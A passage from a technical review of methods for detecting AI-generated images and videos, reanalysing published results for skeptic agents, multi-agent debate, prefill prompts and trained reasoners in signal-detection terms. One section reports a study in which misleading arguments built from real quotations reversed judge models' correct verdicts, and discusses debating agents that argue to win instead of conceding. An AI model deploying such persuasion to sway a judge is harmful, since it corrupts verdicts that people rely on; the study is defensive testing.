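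With M at 1, a single accepted doubt outweighs any number of rejected ones, and neither agent has the job of finding evidence that the picture is real. (In *DVAR* (2026), a later method for videos, one agent has to explain suspicious traces by natural causes such as wind.)

The Internal Skeptic can judge whether a doubt would be a good reason to call the picture generated, but not whether the doubt is true. If the External Skeptic miscounted the fingers, A1 would be just as convincing. Models misjudge many such details. In *GenVideoLens*, Zou, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven annotators check 400 generated videos for 15 kinds of flaw, and compared models' answers with theirs. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had F1 scores of 0.67 and 0.68 on texture, but only 0.19 and 0.08 on lighting and shadows, and about 0.1 on reflections. *Defake-o3* (2026), another later method, aims to replace "speculative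 rationales" with verifiable evidence.

### What the threshold and the number of doubts do

To illustrate such a rule with invented numbers, suppose that the Internal Skeptic accepts 5% of the level-1 doubts about real images and 20% of those about generated ones, judging each doubt independently.

| Doubts listed | M | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 67% | 23% | 1.20 | +0.15 |
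| 5 | 2 | 26% | 2% | 1.37 | +1.32 |
| 10 | 1 | 89% | 40% | 1.49 | −0.50 |

Raising M from 1 to 2 mainly moves the criterion. Listing ten doubts instead of five makes the model more likely to answer "generated", but it also raises d', because each check adds a little evidence. So Inception could in principle make a model better at telling real images from generated ones.

The size of the improvement depends on whether the doubts are independent, and doubts that one model raises about one image probably aren't. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), models scored five aspects of each video separately. Qwen3.5-9B gave all five the same score in 99.8% of its complete answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 55.2%. If doubts rise and fall together like this, ten of them give the Internal Skeptic little more information than one would.

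### AEGIS and Forensics-Bench

AEGIS contains 10,470 videos: 7,304 for training, 2,730 for validation and 436 in the hard test set. For the hard set, Li and colleagues made 107 clips with Sora and 111 with Kling, using prompts that GPT-4o had refined for detail and realism. Half of the 218 real clips come from an earlier dataset and half from YouTube, where the researchers looked for street interviews, wildlife documentaries and vlogs.

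When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the AEGIS training videos, its macro F1 rose from 0.43 to 0.82 on similar videos but only from 0.52 to 0.55 on the hard set. The training videos came from other generators, and what the model learned from them evidently did not carry over to videos from Sora and Kling. This makes a method that needs no training attractive.

Zou and colleagues object that the hard set rests solely on the judgement of one model, Qwen2.5-VL. But Li and colleagues report that they filtered the generated half, the Sora and Kling clips, by hand. They used Qwen2.5-VL to screen about 9,000 web videos that they had collected as real, and discarded around 4,000 that it classed as heavily edited or AI-generated. Their description suggests that the YouTube clips went through this filter. If so, the hard set lacks some of the genuine videos that Qwen2.5-VL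 would wrongly flag, and false alarm rates on it will be too low, particularly for models of the same family.

*Forensics-Bench* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2025) contains 63,292 multiple-choice questions from public datasets of real and faked media. Many concern face swaps and other edits, but the Inception researchers used only items that were entirely real or entirely AI-generated.

That left roughly 200 generated videos and 178 real ones. The generated videos show general scenes and come from two early generators, CogVideo and Open-Sora-Plan. The real ones all show people and come from datasets for detecting manipulated or spoofed faces. A model could therefore get some answers right just from what a video is about.

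The researchers drew a random 10% sample of the benchmark's images. According to the benchmark's counts, more than half of its wholly generated images come from generative adversarial networks, an older type of generator. Most of the others come from diffusion models, many of them early ones such as Stable Diffusion 1.4. Results on these images may not carry over to images from current generators.

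### GPT-4o's results

The researchers tested both the complete method and a version with a neutral first agent in place of the External Skeptic. The table below gives the published hit rates, false alarm rates and accuracies. The other figures are computed from those rates, which the paper rounds to whole percentages, so d' and c are approximate. Where the false alarm rate is 0%, the calculation assumes no false alarms among the 178 real videos and applies the usual correction.

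| Test set | Method | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | c | Balanced accuracy | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | Zero-shot | 19% | 1% | 1.45 | +1.60 | 59% | 59% |
| AEGIS | Neutral agent + Internal Skeptic | 12% | 1% | 1.15 | +1.75 | 55.5% | 56% |
| AEGIS | Inception | 56% | 8% | 1.56 | +0.63 | 74% | 74% |
| Forensics-Bench (video) | Zero-shot | 55% | 5% | 1.77 | +0.76 | 75% | 74% |
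| Forensics-Bench (video) | Chain of thought | 59% | 0% | 3.0 | +1.3 | 79.5% | 78% |
| Forensics-Bench (video) | Neutral agent + Internal Skeptic | 40% | 0% | 2.5 | +1.5 | 70% | 68% |
| Forensics-Bench (video) | Inception | 84% | 8% | 2.40 | +0.21 | 88% | 88% |
| Forensics-Bench (images) | Zero-shot | 56% | 2% | 2.20 | +0.95 | 77% | 69% |
| Forensics-Bench (images) | Chain of thought | 64% | 7% | 1.83 | +0.56 | 78.5% | 72% |
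| Forensics-Bench (images) | Neutral agent + Internal Skeptic | 67% | 34% | 0.85 | −0.01 | 66.5% | 66% |
| Forensics-Bench (images) | Inception | 86% | 49% | 1.11 | −0.53 | 68.5% | 76% |

On AEGIS, balanced accuracy rose by 15 points, almost entirely because the criterion fell by about 1. The rise in d' was only 0.11, with a margin of error of about ±0.6 for 218 videos of each kind, so it could easily be chance. An even-handed threshold with no change in d' would have given about 76%, slightly more than Inception's 74%. Inception is still useful because a user cannot set a chatbot's threshold directly, and the skeptical prompt alone moved it much too far.

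The Forensics-Bench videos give the strongest evidence that Inception can raise sensitivity. The rise in d' from about 1.8 to 2.4 is larger than sampling error would usually produce, and the balanced accuracy of 88% exceeds the 81% that the zero-shot model would have reached with an unbiased threshold. But the real and generated clips in this set show different subjects.

Chain of thought also did surprisingly well on the videos. It caught only slightly more generated videos than the plain question but raised no false alarms, for a d' of about 3.0. A single false alarm would have lowered that to 2.6, so it is not safe to rank it above Inception. Still, writing out its reasoning may have increased the model's sensitivity as much as Inception did, without a skeptical prompt or a second agent.

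On images, d' fell by half. Inception flagged 49% of the real images as generated, compared with 2% for the plain question, and balanced accuracy dropped from 77% to 68.5%. Reported accuracy still rose from 69% to 76%, because about 70% of the sample was generated. With these hit and false alarm rates, Inception is more accurate than the plain question only if more than about 61% of the images are generated. Macro F1 also depends on the share of generated images. It rose from 0.68 to 0.70 on this sample, but with equal numbers of real and generated images, the same rates would give about 0.76 for the plain question and 0.68 for Inception.

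Comparing against the neutral version isolates the effect of the skeptical prompt, because both versions include the Internal Skeptic. Replacing the neutral agent with the External Skeptic lowered c by about 1.1 on AEGIS, 1.3 on the Forensics-Bench videos and 0.5 on the images. It raised d' by 0.4 on AEGIS, which could be chance, and by about 0.25 on the images, but not on the videos. The checking itself seems to contribute to false alarms on images, because even the neutral version flagged 34% of the real ones.

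### Qwen2.5-VL-72B's results

The researchers also ran Inception on the Forensics-Bench items with Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Again, d', c and balanced accuracy are computed from rounded rates.

| Test set | Method | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | c | Balanced accuracy | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | Zero-shot | 18% | 0% | 1.9 | +1.8 | 59% | 58% |
| Video | Chain of thought | 25% | 1% | 1.7 | +1.5 | 62% | 60% |
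| Video | Inception | 74% | 36% | 1.0 | −0.1 | 69% | 70% |
| Images | Zero-shot | 16% | 0% | 1.6 to 2.2 | +1.8 to +2.1 | 58% | 40% |
| Images | Chain of thought | 13% | 1% | 1.2 | +1.7 | 56% | 38% |
| Images | Inception | 87% | 64% | 0.8 | −0.7 | 61.5% | 73% |

Qwen was strongly biased against calling anything generated, so any push toward that answer was likely to help. Balanced accuracy rose by 10 points on videos and 3.5 on images, but the estimated d' fell on both. The zero-shot estimates are unreliable because there were so few false alarms, and bell curves of unequal width could account for some of the drop. Still, these results give no sign that Qwen became better at telling real from generated.

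The paper describes the rise in accuracy on images from 40% to 73% as an 83% improvement. Answering "generated" every time would have achieved most of that gain.

### The case for checking doubts

The researchers base their own argument on how accuracy changes with the number of doubts that the Internal Skeptic settles as valid or invalid. With the External Skeptic, accuracy was higher when the Internal Skeptic had settled more doubts. With the neutral agent, the Internal Skeptic settled fewer doubts, and accuracy was no higher when it settled more. They conclude that skepticism is both effective and necessary.

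The comparison with the skeptical prompt alone supports them more strongly. On AEGIS, adding the Internal Skeptic cut GPT-4o's false alarm rate from 99% to 8%, while the method still caught 56% of the generated videos. With M at 1, the Internal Skeptic had to reject every level-1 doubt for 92% of the real videos and accept at least one for most of the generated videos, without seeing any of the videos. The wording of the doubts must therefore contain information about which videos are generated. Perhaps the External Skeptic describes a visible flaw concretely and an imagined one vaguely. But the two values of d' are similar, so GPT-4o's answers to the plain question already reflected about as much information.

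The trend with the number of settled doubts is harder to interpret, because the experiment did not control that number. An obvious fake has more flaws to describe, so it tends to produce more settled doubts, and it is also easier to classify. Accuracy could therefore rise with the number of settled doubts even if checking more of them never changed a verdict. Running the same videos with different limits on the number of doubts would show whether checking more of them raises d'.

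### What else could explain the gains

The paper calls M = 1 "optimal" for GPT-4o on every test set. For Qwen, it gives M = 2 on videos and M = 1 on images. It doesn't mention choosing these values on separate data, although AEGIS has a validation set for this purpose. If the researchers picked M by its accuracy on the test items, they partly fitted it to the base rate. This is less of a concern for GPT-4o, since the same value was used everywhere. For Qwen, the lower threshold was used on the image sample, which is mostly generated images, and plain accuracy favours a lower threshold there.

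Inception also uses a second model. With GPT-4o, the Internal Skeptic is o3-mini, a reasoning model from January 2025, and with Qwen2.5-VL it is Qwen-Plus. The zero-shot and chain-of-thought tests didn't use a second model. The neutral version did, and was less accurate than a plain question on all three test sets, so adding a reasoning model is not enough by itself, though it may still be necessary. Having GPT-4o check its own doubts would show how much of the result depends on o3-mini.

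Inception also uses more computing power because it questions the models repeatedly about each image. A fairer comparison would use the same number of calls for the plain question, for example by asking it ten times with some randomness and counting the "generated" answers. The count would also provide a graded score.

### Newer models

These experiments used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL, which dates from early 2025. Nobody seems to have repeated them independently or run Inception with current models. *Dissecting Agentic Forensics* (2026) examines related questions about fake images, namely the roles of triage, prompting and the arbitration of evidence.

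Newer models differ in how much they could gain from a method like this. In *WeVisForensics* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 96.0% of Kling videos and 87.5% of Sora 2 videos, so more doubt could add few detections. Qwen3.5-397B detected only 25.0% and 13.5%, so it could improve much more.

GPT-5.5 has the same fault that GPT-4o showed on AEGIS. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, GPT-5.5 almost always answered "real", even though its scores ranked a generated video above the matching real one 62.1% of the time. Under the equal-width assumption, that ranking corresponds to a d' of about 0.44, and even the best threshold would give a balanced accuracy of only about 59%. To do better on these videos, Inception would have to draw out evidence that GPT-5.5's scores do not reflect.

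## Debate between agents with opposing roles

In a debate, one agent argues that a suspicious detail comes from a generator, another argues that it has a natural cause such as wind or camera shake, and a judge decides. Inception also uses two agents, but neither has to look for reasons to call an image real. If the agent arguing for natural causes can explain away weak suspicions, a debate should reduce false alarms without missing many more generated images.

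### How DVAR reaches a verdict

*DVAR* (April 2026) applies this idea to videos in four steps, using GPT-5.4 by default. The system first samples five frames per second, describes the scene from one key frame, and lists "traces", meaning details that seem to break physical expectations. A trace might be a flag that ripples while the trees behind it stay still.

Two agents then debate each trace. The Generative Hypothesis Agent must attribute it to the image generator, and the Natural Mechanism Agent must attribute it to a physical or camera-related cause. Each agent also challenges the other's explanation and defends its own. The debate lasts two rounds by default but ends early if one agent concedes or can't answer a challenge.

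In the third step, a trace with a clear winner scores +1 for "generated" or −1 for "natural". For the rest, the model condenses each explanation to its essentials in a fixed format, and the system compares their lengths in tokens:

Δℓ = ℓ(natural) − ℓ(generative)

If the natural explanation takes 40 tokens and the generative one 25, Δℓ is +15, which favours "generated". This follows Occam's razor, which holds that the explanation needing fewer extra assumptions is more plausible. An arbiter, also a language model, then reads the scores and gives one verdict for the video. *DVAR* gives no formula for weighing a +1 against a +15, so this step relies on the arbiter's judgement. A separate knowledge base supplies notes on common video-generator errors and on natural effects that are easy to mistake for them.

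The length rule may favour "generated" on real videos, because "the generator made an error" is a short explanation for almost anything, while a natural explanation has to include the wind and the camera's shutter. Minimum description length, the theory behind the rule, also penalises a hypothesis for whatever it fails to predict about the data. DVAR measures only the length of the explanation, so it doesn't penalise vagueness.

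### What DVAR's figures can support

The main test used videos from the Buster benchmark, made by generators that the competing trained detectors had not seen. Adding DVAR's parts one at a time gave these results:

| Configuration | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, direct question | 52.3% | 58.1% |
| With trace extraction | 69.1% | 77.1% |
| With debate | 80.0% | 84.0% |
| With explanation lengths | 87.2% | 91.1% |
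| With the knowledge base | 92.2% | 94.7% |

Chain of thought alone reached 57.1% accuracy, and the best trained detector, BusterX++, reached 92.4%. A second debate round raised DVAR's accuracy by 8 points, while further rounds added less than one point. On 4,126 videos from a second benchmark, GenVidBench, DVAR's accuracy was 95.5%.

*DVAR* reports neither the hit rate nor the false alarm rate, and its other figures don't allow anyone to recover them. Let e be the share of wrong answers and t the share of all videos that are generated and correctly labelled. Then:

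F1 = 2t / (2t + e)

The published F1 for GenVidBench, 98.22%, is too high for an accuracy of 95.52%. True positives can't outnumber correct classifications, so that accuracy limits F1 to 97.7%. On Buster, the default run's accuracy and F1 are consistent only if about 69 to 79% of the videos were AI-generated. The figures for a five-round run require 56 to 63%, although both runs supposedly used the same test set.

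Even if the default Buster result is correct, it could mean that the system detected about 90% of the generated videos with no false alarms, or all of them with false alarms on about a quarter of the real videos. Balanced accuracy would be about 95% in the first case and 87% in the second. If the accuracy figures are right, the full system separates these videos much better than asking the model directly, because answering "generated" every time would score at most 79%. This comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from debate.

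According to its paper, DVAR is biased towards suspicion. Because it starts by looking for anomalies, weaker models can mistake natural variation in real videos for signs of generation. Accuracy was 86.1% with GPT-4o and 95.9% with Qwen-3.5-Plus. Heavy compression can also make real footage look generated. When clips are short and have simple, repetitive motion, the agents have little to debate and can miss generated videos.

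### A skeptic and a supporter weigh a claim

*Fact or Fake?* (Sagar, Bennamoun and colleagues, 2026) uses debate to judge whether an image and its caption together make a true claim. The system first gathers evidence about both. A skeptic then tries to refute the claim and a supporter tries to verify it, but each may choose any of four labels: real, false text, fake image, or both fake. Every turn includes a label, a confidence from 0 to 1 and an argument that cites the evidence.

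The system discounts confidence when an agent only repeats itself:

effective confidence = κ × stated confidence

Here κ is 1 if the agent cites something it hasn't cited before, and a fixed value below 1 otherwise. The debate can end early if the agents agree on a label. A judge then reads the transcript, and if its confidence is too low, the system uses the labels from the evidence search instead. The discount discourages repetition, but it rewards new evidence regardless of its quality.

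Sagar and colleagues also tested a version that gave the agents a forensic detector's verdict and confidence as evidence. Accuracy fell from 82% to 76% on MMFakeBench and from 55% to 51% on DGM4. Reported recall fell from 81% to 74% on MMFakeBench and from 61% to 55% on DGM4. This recall appears to be an average over true and false claims, which is the same as balanced accuracy.

On MMFakeBench, the system missed more false claims and rejected more true ones. A change of threshold alone would have reduced one kind of error while increasing the other, so the system must have become worse at telling true claims from false ones. If neither version was biased toward accepting or rejecting claims, d', which measures this ability, fell from about 1.8 to 1.3.

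The main reason is that the detector judges only whether the photograph is real, while many false claims in MMFakeBench pair an unaltered photograph with a misleading caption. The detector can correctly label such a photograph real, but the agents can take that label as support for the caption. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a detector would help agents who were judging only the image. The study also doesn't include a version without the debate, so it can't show what the debate contributes.

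### Debate against a majority vote

Debate uses more computation than a single question. DVAR uses about 81,400 tokens per video, 4.9 times the 16,600 used for the direct question. It can reuse about 50,800 of its tokens from earlier stages, which reduces the actual computation. As with Inception, a fair test would give a simpler method a similar number of tokens, such as a majority vote over repeated answers to the plain question.

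Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026), in *iMAD*, compared debate with a five-answer vote, using Gemini 2.0 Flash on general questions about images and text. These are the results for the three image benchmarks:

| Benchmark | One answer | Five-answer vote | Debate | Tokens, vote | Tokens, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OKVQA | 88.3% | 89.2% | 89.8% | 11,031 | 7,803 |
| VQA-v2 | 77.5% | 77.6% | 81.0% | 14,013 | 8,796 |
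| ScienceQA | 86.0% | 86.2% | 89.4% | 9,833 | 6,777 |

Debate beat the vote on all three while using fewer tokens, but the vote may have been a weak baseline. The study's default temperature was zero, which makes a model's repeated answers nearly identical. If the vote used that setting too, its answers would have varied little, which would explain why voting gained only 0.1 points on VQA-v2.

Debate also changed some answers from right to wrong. On VQA-v2, this happened to 5.7% of all answers, while 9.2% were corrected. Fan and colleagues therefore have a single agent answer first and argue against its own answer. A small classifier checks that response for signs of hesitation and starts a debate only when one seems likely to help. This selective method scored 81.3% on VQA-v2, slightly more than debating every question, and used 3,489 tokens instead of 8,796.

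*MADIAVE* (Huang and Caragea, 2025) matches the number of calls more closely. In the study, GPT-4o inferred unstated attributes of products, such as neckline style, from photographs and titles. With ten calls each, Huang and Caragea report 87.9% for debate and 86.7% for a majority vote. But the 87.9% combines different set-ups, since its scores for the five product categories match each category's best result across different numbers of rounds. Their table for two agents and five rounds, which is the ten-call debate, gives 86.8%, an advantage over the vote of about two products out of 1,610. Two rounds, with only four calls, scored 87.4%, so a short debate may still be worthwhile.

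The largest controlled comparison used text alone. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) tested 23 small open models, comparing a debate among three agents over three rounds with a vote among nine independent answers. Debate scored 91.2% on school mathematics problems and voting scored 91.0%. On commonsense questions, voting scored 80.6% and debate 78.3%. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total because its agents reread one another's arguments. Other studies of text models found similar results. *Debate or Vote* (2025) attributes most of debate's apparent gains to voting, and *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found only a slight average advantage for debate over voting, with many wins and losses cancelling out.

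None of these studies tested whether models can detect generated images, and a simple majority is a poor rule for an over-trusting model. Suppose a model calls a particular generated image "generated" 30% of the time, with independent answers. A majority vote of five answers would catch it only 16% of the time, so voting makes the over-trust worse. Requiring just two "generated" answers out of five would catch it 47% of the time but cause more false alarms. A fair comparison with DVAR would use separate data to choose how many "generated" answers to require. It would also include a single agent that lists traces, considers both explanations and has the same knowledge base, since voting alone is unlikely to fix a model whose direct answers are right about half the time.

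### When both sides miss the same thing

Giving agents opposing roles does not change what each can detect in an image. In DVAR, the same model can find the traces, argue both sides and pick the winner. If it misses a trace in the first step, neither side can raise it.

*Fact or Fake?* describes a case involving a realistic face swap. The detector classified the altered picture as real with high confidence, and the system stopped examining it early. Both debaters then cited the detector's result, and the judge accepted the claim. Ending a debate as soon as the agents agree makes this problem worse, because agents that share an error may agree immediately.

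Agents can also lose their independence when they read one another's answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, found that small text models adopted the majority's answer up to 85.5% of the time. Models that corrected their own answers in isolation were at least as accurate as those that debated, and they used far fewer tokens.

One response is to have different models debate. Ferreira and colleagues found that mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. But across 80 three-model teams, having the same mixed models vote without debating beat debate by an average of 1.0 percentage point. This is stronger support for using different models than for having them argue. *Can You Trust What You See?* found that different vision-language models often miss the same fakes, so some will still get through.

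Agents can also show each other the evidence. In *AIM*, Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026) had agents exchange cropped parts of an image as well as written arguments. On GQA, a set of questions about photographs, accuracy rose from 68.9% with text alone to 77.6% with text and crops. A crop can help an agent that overlooked a small detail, but it can't restore a generator's trace that the image encoder fails to preserve at any scale. The study has no majority-vote comparison, so part of the gain over a single answer could come from extra attempts.

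### When agents argue to win

An agent with an assigned side has to defend it even when the other side is right. In *DVAR*, for example, the generative agent must argue that a real video's compression marks came from a generator, and it may persuade the judge. *DVAR* lets agents concede, but a model told to win may not concede when it should.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Risk Cues*, measured how one-sided argument affects judgements of scam videos. A prosecutor argued that a video was a scam, a defender argued that it was not, and a judge decided. The task was to detect scams rather than generated video, but d' can be calculated from the results. Here the hit rate is the share of scams detected, and a positive c means a bias towards "not a scam". The hit rates in the second to fourth rows are calculated from the published accuracies and false alarm rates.

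| Judge and method | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | c | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B, no arguments | 80.7% | 8.1% | 2.27 | +0.27 | 86% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, prosecution only | 82% | 10.1% | 2.20 | +0.17 | 86% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, defence only | 70% | 4.6% | 2.20 | +0.59 | 82% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, both sides | 77% | 9.7% | 2.03 | +0.28 | 84% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no arguments | 90.8% | 21.8% | 2.11 | −0.27 | 84% |
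| Qwen3-VL-8B, both sides | 92.0% | 24.5% | 2.10 | −0.36 | 84% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained without debate | 87.4% | 4.6% | 2.83 | +0.27 | 91% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained with debate | 85.3% | 2.7% | 2.98 | +0.44 | 91% |

For the larger Qwen model, adding one advocate's argument mostly moved the criterion, and the defender's argument moved it further than the prosecutor's. Adding both arguments returned the criterion almost exactly to where it started but did not improve sensitivity. Prompted debate did little for stronger models either, changing the accuracy of GPT-6.1-sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 by one percentage point or less.

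To test how well judges resist persuasion, the researchers also gave them misleading arguments built from genuine quotations and frames. One such argument reversed 57.6% of the correct verdicts by GLM-4.1V, a small open model, but only 0.8% of those by Claude Opus 5.5. Adding the opposing case and both rebuttals cut GLM-4.1V's reversal rate to 10.5%. An opponent can therefore protect a weak judge from a misleading argument, even if the exchange doesn't make the judge more accurate overall.

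Wang and colleagues add two defences. A program checks that each quotation appears in the cited source and that each cited frame exists. The check catches invented evidence but not misleading readings of real evidence, so they also train the judge on debates with known answers. With this training, the full misleading debate reversed 0.2% of GLM's correct verdicts. For Qwen3-VL-8B, however, ordinary training without debates produced most of the gain in sensitivity. Once the judge had trained on debates, removing the live debate lowered its accuracy from 93.4% to 93.3%, but false alarms on harmless videos that resembled scams rose from 4.4% to 6.1%.

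## Step-by-step inspection and other prompt designs

A prompt can direct a model to particular features of an image, such as texture or lighting, instead of asking it to doubt the image. This could in principle raise sensitivity (d'), because the model may then use evidence it would otherwise ignore. The best-studied method of this kind leaves the question as it is and changes how the answer begins.

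### Writing the start of the answer

A chat model's input has separate fields for general instructions, the user's message and the model's reply. A developer can write the first few words of the reply, which is called prefilling. Because each token of the reply depends on everything before it, the model will continue as if it had written those words.

In *Prefill-Guided Thinking for zero-shot detection of AI-generated images*, Kachwala, Singh and colleagues (2025) asked three small open models, "Is this image real or AI-generated?" In the baseline condition, the model replied freely. In the chain-of-thought condition, the researchers started its reply with "Let's think step by step". In the third, they started it with "Let's examine the style and the synthesis artifacts" (synthesis artifacts are traces left by a generator). They then added a line asking for a final answer and took the verdict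 from what the model wrote next.

The images came from three collections. D3 has web pictures of many subjects and four generated images for each real one, DF40 has faces, and GenImage has mostly objects and animals, with equal numbers of real and generated images. Together they cover 16 generators, including Midjourney and Stable Diffusion XL but nothing as recent as GPT Image 2. The table gives macro F1 on smaller samples of about 2,000 images per collection. The last column shows results when a request to examine style and artifacts was in the user's message instead of a prefill.

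| Model | Test set | Baseline | "Step by step" prefill | "Artifacts" prefill | "Artifacts" request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | D3 | 0.467 | 0.498 | 0.532 | 0.497 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DF40 | 0.423 | 0.488 | 0.612 | 0.488 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GenImage | 0.445 | 0.533 | 0.648 | 0.502 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | D3 | 0.418 | 0.442 | 0.521 | 0.450 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | DF40 | 0.493 | 0.592 | 0.575 | 0.606 |
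| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | GenImage | 0.451 | 0.551 | 0.596 | 0.522 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | D3 | 0.477 | 0.478 | 0.584 | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | DF40 | 0.401 | 0.603 | 0.621 | 0.631 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | GenImage | 0.604 | 0.581 | 0.718 | 0.766 |

The artifacts prefill beat the step-by-step prefill in every case except LLaVA on DF40, and the pattern was the same on the full test sets. Prefilling mattered most for Qwen. Llama did better on two of the three sets when the request was in the user's message. Instructing a model to start its reply with the phrase scored lower than prefilling it in 17 of 18 comparisons.

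### Better detection or a different lean

Kachwala and colleagues report hit rates for each generator but no false alarm rates. The artifacts prefill raised Llama's hit rate for every generator, and tripled it for one, ADM, but a lower threshold for answering "generated" would also raise hit rates.

The GenImage scores are firmer evidence that the artifacts prefill reduced total errors and didn't just exchange one kind for the other. When a test has equal numbers of real and generated images, balanced accuracy can't be lower than macro F1, so Qwen's balanced accuracy with the prefill was at least 64.8%. Its baseline was at most 55.5%, because a macro F1 of 0.445 isn't possible with a higher balanced accuracy. By the same reasoning, LLaVA rose from at most 56% to at least 60%, and Llama from at most 65% to at least 72%.

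The gain might still have come from correcting a bad threshold. If Qwen flagged 2% of the real GenImage photographs as AI-generated at baseline, its macro F1 implies a hit rate of about 12%. An unbiased threshold with the same d' would then give a score of 67%, enough to explain the gain. If it flagged 5%, a new threshold could give at most 60%, so d' must have risen. *FakeVLM-R1* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports a false alarm rate of 3.8% for the same model on other photographs. At that rate the limit would be about 62%, slightly too low to explain the gain, so Qwen probably became somewhat better at telling the images apart. This is weak evidence, since false alarm rates vary with the photographs and the prompt.

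Results with different prefill wordings also suggest that some of the effect is a shift in the model's bias towards one answer. For Qwen, dropping "style" and keeping "synthesis artifacts" changed macro F1 by 0.014 or less, while keeping only "style" lowered it by 0.05 to 0.10. "Let's examine the flaws" gave the best score of all on D3 but only 0.400 on DF40, which is below the baseline, contrary to the paper's claim that every prefill consistently beat it. Calling every face in DF40 generated would have scored 0.376. A strong bias towards "real" could also produce a score of 0.400, but "flaws" presupposes that something is wrong with the picture, as does "synthesis artifacts" to a lesser degree.

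### Does a later verdict explain the gain?

Kachwala and colleagues argue that the model normally settles on an answer early and then writes reasons for it, and that a prefill improves results by giving it time to collect observations first. To test this, they cut each reply off at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its length and asked for a verdict each time. Without a prefill, Qwen was over 85% confident before it had written anything, and its confidence hardly changed. Its macro F1 stayed at 0.42 to 0.47 after the first quarter. With a prefill, its confidence fell sharply at the first quarter and recovered only at the end, while macro F1 rose from 0.40–0.45 to 0.52–0.58.

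This fits Qwen, and LLaVA on two of the three sets. It doesn't fit Llama, which showed no clear relation between confidence and performance, although the artifacts prefill helped it on all three. A dip in confidence also has a simpler explanation, because a model that switches from high confidence that a picture is real to high confidence that it is generated has to pass through low confidence on the way. This happens whether the model is weighing evidence or its own opening words are pushing it toward the opposite answer.

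The choice of prefill changed Qwen's answer in one published example, where it judged the same generated image of a strawberry under both. After "Let's think step by step", it considered texture, lighting, colour and composition, found each of them natural, and answered "real". After the artifacts prefill, it considered nearly the same four features, found the texture too smooth, the lighting too even, the contrast too high and the composition too clean, and correctly judged the image to be generated. But many real photographs of strawberries are also evenly lit and neatly centred, and the example doesn't show what Qwen would have written about one.

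### The best of 168 prompts

Wu and colleagues tested inspection instructions more broadly by searching through 168 prompts. The system prompts ranged from none, through the role of a detection expert, to full guidelines covering generated and edited images. The questions asked the model, for example, to choose between real and fake, check for logical consistency or inspect pixel-level artifacts. Some answer formats required a chain of reasoning and others only a verdict.

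Wu and colleagues report that clear background and a clearly stated task improved accuracy considerably. They chart the spread between prompts for Qwen3-VL-32B but don't give a number for it in the text. They also don't separate the benefit of detailed guidelines from that of simply explaining the task.

The study then tested each model with the prompt that had worked best for it in the search, which used images from AIGIBench, a benchmark with 25 categories of fakes. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 77.2% on the rest of AIGIBench and between 71.9% and 95.7% on five other benchmarks, so its prompt also worked on images that were not used to choose it. The study gives no scores for an ordinary prompt on those benchmarks, so it does not show whether the chosen prompt kept its advantage there.

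The older Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached only 56.6% on GenImage with its winning prompt. With the artifacts prefill, the same model scored at least 64.8% on a balanced GenImage sample. The samples differ, and the winning prompt came from another benchmark, but starting the model's answer with a few chosen words may have helped more here than a long search through instructions.

### Why chain of thought can fail

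The prompt "Let's think step by step" raised macro F1 in eight of the nine comparisons by Kachwala and colleagues, although one gain was only 0.001. The exception was Llama on GenImage, where macro F1 fell from 0.604 to 0.581. In the tests of the Inception method, chain of thought raised GPT-4o's estimated d' on one set of videos but lowered it on images.

The phrase doesn't specify what the steps should examine. In mathematics, a written step gives the model an intermediate result that it can use and sometimes check. But when a model inspects an image of a strawberry, a step such as "the lighting looks natural" is another judgement by the same model, with the same blind spots and bias. Several such remarks can make a wrong first impression look well supported.

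Training models to reason in general doesn't seem to help them much in detecting AI-generated images. *ThinkFake* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested LLaVA-CoT and Mulberry, two 7B models built to reason through visual questions. They scored 53.0% and 53.7% on GenImage, where guessing gives 50%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which wasn't built specifically for reasoning, scored 54.1%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did much better at 78.2%, but GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, scored 75.2%.

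Reasoning can also make a model answer "real" more often without making it better at telling real images from generated ones. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fake-HR1*, trained a detector that can answer with or without written reasoning. Its balanced accuracy was 87.8% with reasoning and 87.9% without. With reasoning, it caught fewer generated images (81.2% against 84.2%) but also mislabelled fewer real ones as generated (5.6% against 8.4%). Overall accuracy was slightly lower with reasoning (86.0% against 86.9%), mainly because about 64% of the test images were generated.

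### Training a model to reason about authenticity

Training can do what a prompt can't, which is to reward the model for being right. Huang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and first trained it on 638 written analyses. A commercial model had written these after being given each image's true label. In the second stage, the model practised on 5,000 images with only the labels "real" and "fake". It wrote eight answers for each image, and a program scored them:

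advantage of an answer = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. The model received rewards for giving a correct verdict, following the required format, and predicting the outputs of three forensic detectors for the image. The format included a checklist with entries such as lighting, edges, surfaces and anatomy.

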